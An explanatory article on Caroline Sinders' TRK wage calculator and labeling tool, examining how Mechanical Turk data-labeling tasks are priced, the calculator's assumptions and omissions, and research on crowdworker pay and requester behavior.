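# Caroline Sinders' TRK Wage Calculator and the Pricing of AI Data Labor

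## What is TRK, and why did Caroline Sinders make it?

Technically Responsible Knowledge (TRK) is an open-source web tool, advocacy project and artwork about how much people are paid to label data for machine learning. The American designer and artist Caroline Sinders released it with a small team on May 14, 2020, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. It consists of a wage calculator, a tool for labeling images and text, and an essay on the research behind them. The calculator converts the price of a labeling task into a day's pay and compares the result with a wage floor for Washington State, where Amazon has its headquarters. TRK is part of Feminist Data Set, a multi-year art project in which Sinders examines each step of building a machine-learning system from an intersectional feminist standpoint.

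TRK mainly addressed Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, which opened in 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Sinders wrote in the launch post that journalists could use the calculator to check whether a company pays fairly, workers could check their own pay, and employers could set a better price. In an interview for The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence*, she said she mainly wanted to reach small startups, research labs and artists who buy this kind of work without knowing how long it takes.

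### Data labeling and Mechanical Turk

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have described. A model learning to recognize stop signs needs many photographs, taken from different angles and in different light, that someone has confirmed show stop signs. Data labeling is the work of attaching these descriptions or categories to images, text or other data. Each label takes little work, but a large data set may need millions, and companies and universities often bought this work from crowds of strangers online.

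On Mechanical Turk, buyers, called requesters, posted batches of tasks and set a flat price for each completed task, however long it took. Workers picked tasks from a list and did them in a web browser. They were independent contractors, so minimum-wage laws did not apply to them. The Nation put the workforce at more than a million people worldwide, with the most in the United States and India second, and gave an estimate of about $2 an hour for their average earnings. CrowdFlower, which the data company Appen bought in 2019, ran a similar service. Sinders' research also covers Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance jobs.

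A requester on such a platform could see the number of tasks and the price of each, but not how many hours the work would take. Sinders has illustrated the problem with a hypothetical offer of 20 euros for help, which is generous if the help takes five minutes but poor if it takes two hours. The calculator includes working time alongside the number of tasks and their price.

### From IBM Watson to Feminist Data Set

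Sinders studied photography at New York University, with an emphasis on photojournalism and portraiture, and then took a master's degree at the university's Interactive Telecommunications Program, where she became interested in how people use and misuse online tools. She later worked at IBM Watson, IBM's AI division. In the Conversations on Applied AI podcast interview *Caroline Sinders*, she said she worked between the research scientists and the product designers, figuring out what a piece of language software did well or badly and helping to build documentation and demonstrations for outsiders. TRK's calculator has much in common with those demonstrations. Sinders said in the same interview that she would rather build a small experiment for people to play with than explain a point in words.

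At IBM in 2015, Sinders began to ask where Watson's training data came from and who had sorted it. She told The Nation that her colleagues did not see why she was asking, since their job was to build the system. After an art project, the question eventually led her to the crowdwork platforms.

In *Building a Feminist Data Set for a Feminist AI*, Sinders (2017) says the project grew out of a fellowship on the alt-right, during which she compiled a dictionary of the hate speech its members used on social networks. She realized that such material could train a machine-learning system, and she wanted to make something with the opposite effect. In October 2017 she held the first Feminist Data Set workshop at SPACE Art and Technology in London. Participants brought texts such as Donna Haraway's *Cyborg Manifesto*, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and lyrics by the musician Peaches, and spent two days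 debating what to include and how to label it.

The project's standard is intersectional feminism, which holds that gender affects a person's life together with race, disability, age and other parts of identity. Sinders applies this standard to the text itself. An article reporting that men and women earn different amounts addresses a feminist issue, but it would pass her test only if it also distinguished the pay of Black, Latina, Indigenous, trans and white women. In *Artist Caroline Sinders on Feminist Data*, an interview with the Dutch technology institute Waag, she called the approach "slow data" and contrasted it with the usual practice of collecting as much as possible. In *Feminist Data Set*, a later essay for the Goethe-Institut, she conceded that white women and cisgender women were still over-represented among the authors in the collection, and counted this as one of the project's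 failures.

After collecting texts, Sinders planned to label them, choose an algorithm, train a model, and design a chatbot that would use it. Her workshop had relied on volunteers, but for labeling she would need to hire people at some point. In Reimagining the Internet's *Caroline Sinders Wants to Design Online Spaces for Safety*, she asked whether a system with equitable output fixes anything if the process of building it was not equitable. In *Caroline Sinders*, Raspi (2022) reports that she asked the same question about her own project, where she had to decide whether hiring people to clean the data would be fair to them.

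No labeling platform she looked at met the standard, but she gave different reasons for rejecting CrowdFlower. In the launch post, she grouped it with Mechanical Turk as a service that underpaid its workers. In the interview with Reimagining the Internet, she said only that she could not find enough data about CrowdFlower to be sure of its values. The second account is more careful, and it fits her purpose of deciding what she could use in good conscience.

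Sinders compares her work with the Toaster Project, in which the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build an ordinary commercial toaster from raw materials. Thwaites smelted iron ore and made his own plastic. The finished toaster technically worked, but it was so misshapen that Sinders doubts anybody should cook with it. A far better one sells for $15 or $20, and Thwaites's attempt gives some idea of how much mining, chemistry and labor goes into making it. Sinders wants to show what goes into software in the same way. If she were building the toaster, she says, she would have to ask who made each small screw and how she got it. On a machine-learning project, those questions extend to the people who label the data.

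The comparison fits Feminist Data Set better than TRK. Sinders expects Feminist Data Set's final model to be misshapen too, because its sources range from articles to poems and song lyrics, and she does not think it will be useful to anyone but her. But she wanted other people to be able to use TRK.

### The fellowship research and the team

Sinders did the research for TRK as a 2019 Mozilla Foundation fellow. She interviewed more than a dozen people who worked through CrowdFlower, Mechanical Turk and Fiverr, including crowdworkers in the United States and India, along with academics who study labor on Mechanical Turk. She also talked to people who buy this labor: artists, laboratory researchers, startups and employees of large technology companies. She concluded from these conversations that even buyers who meant to pay well were underpaying by accident.

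She also did tasks on Mechanical Turk herself. Her accounts differ on whether this lasted a few weeks or a month. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that she worked about 40 hours in total and timed herself on each task. She used these timings when she designed the calculator.

Designers commonly do this kind of research before they build something, and it served that purpose. Interviews with a dozen or so workers and various buyers can show how someone comes to misprice a task, but not how many requesters do it or how much of the low pay on Mechanical Turk came from honest mistakes. And 40 hours of work by one newcomer is little evidence of how fast someone who has labeled images for years works.

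Sinders researched and designed TRK. In *TRK Wage Calculator*, Sinders (2020) credits Cade Diehm with creative direction, Ian Ardouin Fumat with development, and Rainbow Unicorn with graphic design and branding.

The team left out a large part of the original plan, which was for requesters to pay workers through the site. Sinders realized that handling other people's payments would turn the project into a startup, and she did not have the money for that. The calculator became her substitute. It shows what a payment amounts to but cannot enforce a wage, so a requester can see that a price is too low and still go ahead with it.

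### The labeling tool

The other half of TRK is software for doing the labeling. Sinders built it to run in a browser so that people who don't write code could use it, and offered it to artists and researchers as an alternative to Mechanical Turk. The team describes the tool most fully in *TRK*, an entry for the European design platform Distributed Design, and Sinders has added some details in interviews. The process runs roughly as follows.

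1. The requester uploads a set of images or texts and describes it: what the data contains, who is responsible for it, when they made it and what they intend to do with it. Where the material calls for a warning, the description carries one.
2. A worker sees a preview of the data set in words only, before any of the images.
3. The worker accepts or rejects the job.
4. A worker who accepts can add some personal details, such as a name or a home country, or leave them out.
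5. The software writes the requester's description and whatever the workers chose to add into the data set as plain text, at the top of the file.

The team gives the example of a poetry data set. Its opening lines might record that it contains English-language poems from the United States, Britain and Australia, that the project dates from 2018, that five people labeled the data, and that it was meant for generating poetry with AI. Someone who found the file years later could then learn its purpose without tracking down its makers.

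Sinders took the idea from "Datasheets for Datasets", a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who proposed that every data set come with a document explaining its purpose, contents and origins. TRK puts a short version of this document inside the file and adds information about the labelers, who are usually anonymous in the finished product. In Silicon Republic's *How this machine learning researcher brings art and data together* (2022), Sinders called this a way "to sign a dataset", as an artist signs a picture. The team also thought that an auditor looking for the source of a bias might want to know who applied the labels and where they lived. The record will have gaps because workers may decline to appear in it, and later users can delete the lines because they are plain text.

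Workers on Mechanical Turk could also turn tasks down, but they knew less about the tasks when they decided. Sinders complained that descriptions on such platforms often left workers unsure what they were about to look at, which matters a good deal when the images may be violent. TRK requires anyone posting a task to describe it.

But the tool has no payment system, so it replaces only part of Mechanical Turk, and requesters have to pay people some other way. It works best for a group that already knows who will do the labeling, such as a laboratory with its own assistants or an artist with a few collaborators. Sinders told Conversations on Applied AI that a few research labs had set up their own copies.

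### TRK as an artwork

Sinders argued that this work is art in *In Defense of Useful Art*, an essay published by Pioneer Works in July 2020. She counts white papers, workshops and software among her artworks, alongside objects made for a gallery. She draws on two precedents. Arte Útil, or "useful art", is a project by the artist Tania Bruguera about art that has a wholly practical function. Critical design, which Sinders associates with Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, uses the methods of product design to imagine products outside the demands of the market. TRK borrows from both. It has a practical use, and it also criticizes the ordinary interface of a labeling platform by showing that somebody could have designed it differently.

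In the same essay, Sinders wrote that if the machine-learning pipeline is death by a thousand cuts, TRK is "one band aid for one small cut". She said that fixing the deeper inequities would take legislation and large changes in society.

The Nation called the calculator a "mathematical provocation" rather than a genuine tool. That is partly right, since a designer who wanted to give requesters everywhere accurate local advice would not have based it on the home state of the company she was criticizing. But Sinders described it as both. She told Motherboard that TRK was still in alpha, an early and incomplete version, and that she hoped it would provoke researchers and companies into rethinking what they considered fair. She also said she wanted it to be useful to workers, and to clients who were trying to do better but lacked the means. Her theory of useful art allows for both aims, so the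 calculator could criticize Amazon and also help a graduate student set a price.

The gallery exhibitions were mostly of TRK's parent project, Feminist Data Set. Sinders' *Feminist Data Set*, the project page on her website, lists showings at Yerba Buena Center for the Arts, the SOHO20 gallery, SPACE and the Resonate festival, among others. Ars Electronica's *Feminist Data Set* records another at the Ars Electronica festival in Austria, and the essay on useful art includes a photograph of the project installed at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London. Sinders' essay and interviews about TRK mention no exhibition of TRK itself, which the public encountered as a website. TRK did attract some notice as design, and The Index Project's *TRK* (2021) is its entry in that year's round of an international design award.

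The team published the code on GitHub under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse it. It is uncertain whether the original website or repository is still online, but existing copies can work without them.

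## How does the calculator turn a task price into a wage, and what does it leave out?

The calculator has three sliders, for the number of tasks, the price of each task and the time each one takes. Sinders gave The Nation the example of a $50 offer to label 1,000 images, or 5 cents each. A worker who needs 10 seconds per image can label 360 in an hour and earn $18. At 30 seconds per image the hourly wage falls to $6, and at one minute to $3. The full job pays $50 whether it takes the worker under three hours or more than sixteen.

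Sinders and the press described the calculator's inputs and results rather than its formula, so the arithmetic here is a reconstruction. With prices in dollars and times in minutes, it runs:

- hourly wage = 60 × price per task ÷ minutes per task
- hours of work = number of tasks × minutes per task ÷ 60
- break-even price = wage floor × minutes per task ÷ 60

The break-even price is the lowest task price that meets the wage floor. The number of tasks doesn't affect the hourly wage, since a larger batch just adds work at the same rate. An error in the time matters as much as an error in the price. A requester who enters 30 seconds for a task that takes a minute will see twice the true wage.

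### The working day

In New Design Congress' *“Technically” Responsible*, the research essay accompanying the tool, Cade Diehm and Sinders wrote that the calculator places tasks within an eight-hour work day. But nobody labels images for eight hours without a break, and contractors aren't paid for breaks.

Sinders told Reimagining the Internet that the team allowed for breaks by taking five minutes off every hour, following a guideline for remote work, and then subtracting a 45-minute lunch and one more break. They also looked at how often McDonald's gives its staff breaks, because people often say that gig work is better than flipping burgers, and McDonald's pays for breaks. The team ended up with six and a half hours of actual work in the day.

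The Nation reported that labeling 3,200 images for 32 cents each, at two minutes an image, would earn a worker less than $63 a day. That fits TRK's working day of six and a half hours, which brings in $62.40 at $9.60 an hour. A full eight hours without breaks would bring in $76.80. The whole job pays $1,024 for about 107 hours of labeling, which would take a little over 16 of TRK's working days, or 13 and a third eight-hour days without breaks.

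The team's own target price fits the same arithmetic. Sinders said they started from a living wage of about $16 an hour in Seattle, a figure they found in newspapers. Eight hours at $16 is $128, and a worker with six and a half paid hours has to earn $19.69 in each to make that much. Sinders remembered the result as "over $19". The team timed themselves and tried a small online experiment that The New York Times had published, then assumed 20 seconds per task. At that speed a worker completes 180 tasks an hour, so each task has to pay about 11 cents, which is the minimum Sinders gave.

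At 20 seconds a task, a worker would complete 1,170 tasks in six and a half hours, which Sinders admitted was "still a pretty hard day". If tiredness slows the worker to 25 seconds a task, the day's pay at 11 cents a task drops from about $129 to $103.

One example in the project's Distributed Design entry gives the price of 1,000 tasks at 4 cents each as $400, when it is $40. At 20 seconds a task, $40 works out at $7.20 an hour, while $400 would be $72. The error is in the description and is not evidence of a fault in the software. The entry's other example is correct. A one-minute task at 10 cents pays $6 an hour, which the team rightly called unfair.

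### Eleven dollars or sixteen?

The published accounts don't settle which wage the calculator used for comparison. In the launch post, Sinders wrote that the tool defines a living wage by Washington State's standards and that the state's minimum wage is "around $11". Motherboard reported that she set the rate at $11 and that the tool notifies users when a task pays less than the minimum. The $16 figure comes from her later interview. The team may have designed the tool with $16 and released it with $11, or $11 may have triggered the warning while $16 served as a goal.

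The same task price can meet one of the two wage floors and miss the other. A 20-second task priced at 8 cents pays $14.40 for an hour of work and $93.60 for TRK's six-and-a-half-hour day. That is more than the $88 a worker would earn for eight hours at $11, but about $34 less than the $128 for eight hours at $16.

The $11 was also out of date. FRED's *State Minimum Wage Rate for Washington*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database, lists $11.00 as the rate for 2017. The rate rose to $11.50 in 2018, $12.00 in 2019 and $13.50 in 2020. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Minimum wage rises in 2020; so do other wage requirements* (2019) gives January 1 as the date of the last increase, more than four months before TRK came out. State law let employers pay 14- and 15-year-olds 85 percent of the minimum, but even that was $11.48 in 2020, more than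 TRK's floor.

Even the correct minimum would not have been a living wage. Washington's voters had set the minimum in a 2016 ballot initiative, whereas researchers calculate a living wage by adding up what a household has to buy. *Still Struggling to Make Ends Meet* (Fredericksen, 2020), published two months before TRK's release, did this for Washington using 2019 costs. Its budget covers food, rent, transportation, health care, personal items and taxes, with a further tenth for savings. A single adult working full-time needed $18.78 an hour statewide and $22.70 in King County, which contains Seattle. A single parent with two young children needed $36.89 statewide.

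The University of Washington (2020) published a lower "self-sufficiency" wage that October, based on a leaner budget in which a person cooks every meal at home and spends nothing on travel or entertainment. For a single adult, it was $17.61 an hour in King County and $8.69 in Lincoln County, in the east of the state. The team's $16 for Seattle was a little below the University of Washington's figure for King County and about 30 percent below Fredericksen's. Their $11 was less than three-fifths of Fredericksen's statewide figure, although someone in Lincoln County could have lived on it. If Motherboard's account of the released version is right, TRK is more accurately described as a minimum-wage calculator that uses an old minimum.

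Anyone who runs a copy of the tool today would need to raise its $11 floor. Washington's minimum wage is $17.13 in 2026, so a task price that just meets the floor pays 64 percent of the state minimum. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries has announced a rate of $17.73 from January 1, 2027. Seattle's minimum is higher, at $21.30, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seattle’s 2026 Minimum Wage* (2025).

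### One rate for everyone

Diehm and Sinders wrote in their essay that the cost of a task must take into account the minimum and living wages where the workers live, and that the interface checks a set of tasks against "geographical labor law". But none of the three sliders is for location, and both Motherboard and The Nation describe a single comparison with Washington.

Sinders told Reimagining the Internet how the team chose Washington's minimum wage. They started with the two largest groups of workers on Mechanical Turk, those in the United States and those in India, and chose the United States because living there costs more. They then looked for the state with the highest minimum wage, which was Amazon's home state, a result Sinders called "pure poetry" for an art project. That is a good reason for an artwork to use Washington's wage, but the calculator gives requesters the same answer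 whether they hire people in Seattle, Yakima or Bangalore. The New Design Congress essay is best read as describing what a fuller version would do.

### How long does the task take?

The calculator depends on how long a task takes, which the requester usually doesn't know. Someone outside the company, such as a journalist checking whether it pays fairly, may know even less. Diehm and Sinders' essay quotes a Mechanical Turk listing from The Atlantic that offered 80 cents for reading a restaurant review and answering a survey about it, with a 45-minute limit. A worker who took ten minutes would have made $4.80 an hour, and one who took the full 45 would have made $1.07. The listing as quoted doesn't show how long the task usually took.

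Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019) had already found a way to avoid guessing how long tasks take. In *Fair Work*, they built a script for Mechanical Turk that asks workers how long a task took and combines their answers. The resulting estimates of what a task should pay were more accurate than the requesters' own, and the times workers reported were close to the times the researchers observed. TRK does not collect times from workers, but a requester can pay a few people to try a sample of the tasks first and enter their times instead of a guess.

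### Unpaid time

The sliders also cover only the minutes a worker spends on the task itself. People on Mechanical Turk also had to find tasks, and they sometimes worked on tasks that never paid. Toxtli, Suri and Savage measured how much time this took in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021). They had 100 workers install a browser extension for a week, and the workers completed 40,903 tasks in that time. The extension recorded time spent on tasks and time spent elsewhere on the site searching the listings, watching for new work from a particular requester, writing messages or checking whether a payment had arrived. It also counted tasks that workers gave up and tasks that expired before workers could submit them.

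The median worker spent 33 percent of the day's working time on these unpaid activities. The median wage was $3.76 an hour counting only time on paid tasks, and $2.83 counting unpaid time as well. It fell by a quarter rather than a third because the worker with the median wage need not have the median share of unpaid time.

Toxtli and colleagues chose to undercount unpaid time by leaving out breaks and time spent reading instructions, since researchers disagree about whether these belong with paid work. The unpaid share also varied a good deal within a fairly small sample. It was 23.4 percent for workers in the United States and 45.4 percent for workers in India, although the difference in unpaid time between the two groups was not statistically significant. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which gave them access to some restricted tasks, had an unpaid share of 19.8 percent,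 against 42.5 percent for everyone else. A third is a reasonable round number for the platform as a whole, but an individual worker's share could be far from it.

Unpaid time raises the fair price of a task. To earn a worker $11 an hour, a two-minute task has to pay about 37 cents. If a third of the worker's time is unpaid, they have to earn that $11 in 40 minutes, so the price rises to 55 cents. If 23.4 percent is unpaid, as it was for the American workers, the price is 48 cents.

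The TRK team shortened the workday to account for breaks but not searching. The study left breaks out, so applying both adjustments doesn't count any time twice. The table gives the break-even price of a two-minute task under each assumption.

| Wage floor | Task time only | With TRK's breaks | With a third of working time unpaid | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.00 (TRK's reported floor) | $0.37 | $0.45 | $0.55 | $0.68 |
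| $13.50 (Washington's minimum in 2020) | $0.45 | $0.55 | $0.68 | $0.83 |
| $16.00 (the team's living wage for Seattle) | $0.53 | $0.66 | $0.80 | $0.98 |
| $17.13 (Washington's minimum in 2026) | $0.57 | $0.70 | $0.86 | $1.05 |
| $18.78 (Fredericksen's living wage for 2019) | $0.63 | $0.77 | $0.94 | $1.16 |

The Nation's 32-cent job pays less than every price in the table, so TRK's result for it was right despite the outdated floor. The omissions matter more when a requester pays 45 or 50 cents and takes the result as proof that the pay is fair.

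### Taxes, insurance and the supply of work

Sinders acknowledged that the calculator leaves out taxes, and Motherboard noted that freelancers in many countries pay more tax than employees do. In the United States, a self-employed person pays both the employer's and the worker's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. Fredericksen budgeted $133 a month for a single adult's health care, assuming a plan through an employer, so a contractor without such a plan would have to earn more than Fredericksen's $18.78 to live equally well. WageIndicator, which collects wage data, has built a tool called the Living Tariff that estimates the daily income freelancers and gig workers need, counting more than basic living costs.

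Finally, TRK's daily figure assumes that a full day of work is available. The median worker in Toxtli and colleagues' study completed 30 tasks a day, spent an hour and seven minutes on them, and earned $8.07. The most tasks anyone finished in one day was 1,149, slightly fewer than the 1,170 that Sinders' 11-cent price requires. Some of these workers may have wanted only an hour's work, and not all their tasks took 20 seconds. But on an open platform, a batch of 3,200 images goes to whoever picks up the tasks first, and a worker who gets 50 of them earns a fair wage for only a small part of the day.

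## Does showing requesters the hourly wage raise pay?

Even an accurate calculator raises nobody's pay unless requesters who see a low hourly wage go on to offer more. Sinders expected that some would, because she thought they were underpaying by mistake. In her Pioneer Works essay, she wrote that Mechanical Turk's interface often worked against labs and individuals who were trying to price fairly. Her argument has five steps:

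1. The platform asks the requester for a price per task.
2. Nothing on the screen turns that price into an hourly wage.
3. A requester who doesn't know how long the task takes guesses too short a time, and so offers too little without meaning to.
4. A display of the hourly wage exposes the mistake.
5. The requester raises the price.

The argument applies only to requesters who underpay by accident. A requester who knows that a task pays $3 an hour, and posts it because people will accept that rate, learns nothing from the calculator.

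It can be hard to tell whether a requester is underpaying by mistake or on purpose. Diehm and Sinders' New Design Congress essay quotes a Mechanical Turk listing that offered $1 for a 15-minute psychological questionnaire, which is $4 an hour by the requester's own time estimate. The requester may not have worked out the hourly wage, in which case TRK would have helped, or may have worked it out and posted the task anyway. The essay also describes a clearer case of deliberate low pay, in which the transcription company Rev cut its freelancers' pay by more than 30 percent in 2019 without announcing it.

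### How much did Mechanical Turk pay?

The best-known source for the figure of $2 an hour is *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Its data came from a browser extension that recorded when 2,676 workers accepted and submitted 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 111 workers, or 4 percent, earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. Some workers accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, which made each task look longer than it was. Correcting for this raises the median to $2.11.

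The extension was meant to show workers the effective hourly wage of tasks. They had something like TRK's calculator, but with recorded times instead of guesses, and nearly all still earned less than the minimum wage. The study had no comparison group, so the extension may still have helped them somewhat.

In *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) reported much higher pay. They all worked for CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk and other services, and they used 26 million completed assignments from its database. Mean pay rose from $5.48 an hour in the second half of 2015 to $6.85 by the end of 2019. They called the $2 figure an outlier and argued that a median doesn't reflect the occasional well-paid task. A worker who does nine tasks for $1 and one for $20 earns an average of $2.90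 a task, but the median is $1.

That objection is fair for a median across tasks, but Hara and colleagues' $1.77 is a median across workers. They divided each worker's total earnings by that worker's total time, so the $20 task counts in full. Most of the disagreement comes from what each team averaged. Hara and colleagues' mean across tasks, excluding tasks that paid nothing, was $6.53, which is within Moss and colleagues' range. The mean across tasks is higher than the mean across workers because a small number of workers did many of the well-paid tasks.

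Where workers live also affects the figures. An International Labour Organization survey, reported by Gizmodo, found that workers on Mechanical Turk and four similar platforms averaged $4.43 an hour, or $3.31 counting unpaid time. The average was $4.70 in North America and $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific. Hara and colleagues did not know where the workers they studied lived.

The median across workers is the better measure of what a typical worker earned, though it counts a newcomer who tried the site for an afternoon as much as someone who worked there every day. Hara and colleagues' volunteers may also have included too few of the most experienced workers, who had less need of the extension. But none of these averages, including CloudResearch's, reaches $7.25.

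### Who was paying so little?

Hara and colleagues also calculated what each requester paid. The median was $4.57 an hour, but some very generous requesters pulled the mean up to $11.58. Only 4,473 requesters, somewhat over a quarter, paid more than $7.25 an hour. These figures leave out tasks that workers started but abandoned.

Thousands of requesters might have corrected their pay with a calculator, but most of them posted very little work. The median requester in the data posted six tasks, while one requester posted 405,709, more than a tenth of the total. Hara and colleagues concluded that a relatively small group of requesters who posted large volumes of low-paying tasks was holding wages down. Data transcription accounted for more than 300,000 tasks, at a median of $1.24 an hour. The nearly 50,000 video evaluation tasks paid better, at a median of $10.30 an hour.

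This seriously weakens the case that better information would raise pay across the platform. Even if all the startups, labs and artists Sinders hoped to reach had paid more, workers would still have found many pages of low-paid transcription tasks. Large requesters also had more reason to resist, since adding 5 cents to every recorded task would have cost the median requester 30 cents and the largest about $20,000. The logs don't record anyone's intentions, but a company that buys 400,000 tasks has good reason to find out how long one takes.

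The same data do support the second step of Sinders' argument. A requester who looked only at a task's price knew very little about its hourly wage, because price explained only 18 percent of the variation in hourly pay between batches of tasks. Higher-priced tasks did tend to pay better by the hour. Hara and colleagues' model predicts $2.06 an hour for a 1-cent task and $8.84 for a $1 task.

### How requesters chose a price

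For *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024), researchers and students interviewed 52 people who had bought data work for AI projects. Of these, 46 had used Mechanical Turk, and 38 were buying for research rather than for a commercial product. Not everyone explained how they set pay, and the answers the paper lists total 36. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what TRK's calculator could have added in each case.

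| How they set the price | Requesters | What an hourly wage display could add |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum wage or slightly more, times a guessed duration | 13 | Little, since they had already done the calculation |
| An arbitrary sum, such as 50 cents | 11 | The hourly wage, which they hadn't worked out |
| A set amount for each type of question or task | 5 | A check on whether the amount was reasonable |
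| The budget divided by the number of tasks | 3 | A reason to buy fewer labels or find more money |
| Instructions from a boss or academic adviser | 2 | Something to show the boss |
| The platform's suggestion | 2 | A check on the suggestion |

The 11 people who picked an arbitrary sum are the requesters Sinders had in mind, and they are good evidence that accidental mispricing was common. The 13 in the first row already thought in hourly terms, often with a target of $12, but the wage they actually paid depended on how well they estimated the time a task took. Twelve of the interviewees made a rough estimate by themselves, nine had colleagues in their lab try the task, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. TRK's time slider also relies on the requester's estimate, so it would not have made those estimates more accurate.

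It is also uncertain whether requesters usually underestimate how long tasks take. Diehm and Sinders found that clients they interviewed often did, but Moss and colleagues say that the time requesters advertise for surveys is typically longer than workers need. Both may be right, since a researcher can test a questionnaire on a few friends, while the time needed to label images is harder to judge. An advertised time may also include a margin for slow readers. A requester who overestimates the time and prices by the hour will pay more than intended.

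Rothschild and colleagues recruited participants partly through students' professional networks and do not present them as representative. The group leans toward academic researchers, whom Sinders particularly wanted to reach, and provides little evidence about the companies that posted hundreds of thousands of tasks.

The interviews also show that requesters knew little about the people they were hiring. Many described them as the general public, and one called them "strangers on the platform". Requesters worried a great deal about "bad actors" who would click through a task at random to collect the money. They blamed workers for bad data, but nobody credited workers for good data. Some academics were uneasy that workers were motivated by pay at all.

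This suspicion can cost workers money that the calculator doesn't account for. One requester rejected work from people who finished much faster than the team's own trials suggested was appropriate. When the price per task is fixed, people raise their hourly wage by working faster, but under this rule a skilled worker could lose the whole payment for being quick. A requester might be satisfied with a price that the calculator shows as $15 an hour, then refuse to pay the fastest workers.

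A few interviewees had selfish reasons to pay more. One offered at least $20 an hour because they believed this would bring good annotations. Another compared costs and found that workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification were cheaper overall, despite the higher price, because their work was so much better. This argument might persuade a requester who wouldn't raise pay out of fairness, but TRK compares pay with a wage floor and doesn't show whether paying more brings better work or lowers the overall cost.

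Sinders later helped write *Ethics of Data Work* (Yang, Strippel and colleagues, 2025), which reported on discussions that the Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin, held with data workers and academics. In the focus group with academics, even well-intentioned researchers had trouble turning their ethical concerns into concrete practices. Many had little experience with data work and did not know where to begin. This supports Sinders' view that good intentions often fail for lack of practical help. It also suggests that researchers need more help than a single number, since they have to write clear instructions, answer questions and decide when to reject work as well as set a price. The team was developing another tool to help academics write task instructions.

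### Informing requesters and changing the payment

In 2017, researchers tested opinion on a stricter approach. They posted a dummy task on Mechanical Turk that told workers they could not do it because it paid less than their local minimum wage, then asked what they thought of the rule. Among workers who gave an opinion, two-thirds of Indians favored it and two-thirds of Americans opposed it. The researchers also asked requesters, a majority of whom supported paying the minimum wage, though only 20 percent would enforce it.

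Indian and American workers may have responded differently because they thought about which jobs they would lose. A task that pays too little for the United States may still meet the minimum in India, so the rule could shut Americans out of work that Indians could keep doing. The dummy task also turned workers away without offering them higher pay. Americans who opposed the rule may have objected to losing the task, and might have welcomed a rule that raised its pay.

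The requesters' answers are more damaging to Sinders' argument. She assumes in its last step that people who want to pay fairly will do so once they know how. Most requesters endorsed the principle, but far fewer were ready to act on it. They were stating intentions rather than making payments, and refusing underpriced work is a bigger commitment than adding a few cents to one task, but the gap is still large. The researchers also released a free service that looked up a worker's local minimum wage from their internet address, which would have given TRK the location setting it lacked.

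Fair Work, a 2019 script by Whiting and colleagues, changes the payment itself. A requester adds one line of code to the task page. After workers report their times, the script automatically pays a bonus if the task price falls short of the minimum wage. In Sinders' example, a job pays $50 for labeling 1,000 images. If workers reported a minute per image, a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would come to about $121, so the script would add about $71.

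TRK requires more decisions from a requester than Fair Work does. A requester using TRK has to find the calculator, guess how long the task takes, notice that the wage is too low, and choose to spend more, then repeat this for each new kind of task. A requester using Fair Work decides once, at the start, before knowing how much the bonuses will cost. Workers then get the bonuses unless the requester removes the script. Because Fair Work uses times that come from workers, it also corrects for requesters misjudging how long tasks take, a mistake that the 13 minimum-wage payers in Rothschild and colleagues' interviews were likely to make.

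But Fair Work is also voluntary, and its estimates could be accurate even if few requesters installed it. Someone who wants cheap labor can ignore a script as easily as a calculator, and requesters have to hear about either tool before they can use it. Among Rothschild and colleagues' interviewees, 17 had learned to use the platforms from colleagues and 15 from the platforms' documentation. A wage display on the page where requesters entered a price would have reached all of them, but only Amazon could have added one.

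TRK's effect on pay is an open question. Diehm and Sinders' essay doesn't say how many people used the calculator or how many raised a price afterward. A fairly simple test would be to show the hourly wage to half of a group of requesters before they post a task, then compare what the two halves pay. Without such a test, the best sign that persuasion works is the 25 percent rise in average pay that Moss and colleagues found between 2015 and 2019. They suggested that academics' norms had shifted after public discussion of fair pay, that requesters were competing for workers, or both, but their data can't separate the two explanations. The rise also came before TRK's release.

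### Unequal power

A more basic objection is that pay was low because workers couldn't refuse it. Requesters could set any price, and there was usually someone who needed the money enough to accept. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes this from experience. She began working on the platform in 2015, after an illness forced her to work from home, and came to rely on it as a full-time job. She told people who said workers were choosing to accept low pay that she had "no meaningful choice".

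In Moss and colleagues' survey of American workers, by contrast, about 56 percent described Mechanical Turk as paid leisure and only 7.5 percent as full-time work, while 20 percent used the money for essential living expenses. Most said they would rather stay on the platform than take a typical job in retail or food service. But 65 percent said they were underpaid, and the survey counted someone who did a few tasks a week the same as someone who did them all day. Kauffman's situation was not typical, but people in it had the most to lose from low pay and were the least able to turn it down.

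Mechanical Turk gave requesters an approval rating for each worker but gave workers no way to rate requesters or talk to one another. Turkopticon, which the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built with workers, let workers review requesters and warn each other about bad ones. By 2013 it was getting 100,000 page views a month, according to Diehm and Sinders. Turkopticon also provided information, but to workers, who could use it to avoid a bad requester whether or not that requester cared about fairness.

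Ratings help only if workers have better work to move to, and they don't give workers a say in the platform's rules. Turkopticon has since become what Yang and colleagues call a worker-advocacy group. It publishes guidelines that ask requesters to pay fairly, estimate times properly and explain why they reject work. Kauffman and another member, Alexis Chávez, are among Sinders' co-authors on that paper. Rothschild and colleagues say that Turkopticon and a similar project, Dynamo, tried to make platforms take responsibility for workers, but the platforms resisted and the burden fell back on the workers. They concluded that requesters were a more promising target, which gives some support to Sinders' decision to address them.

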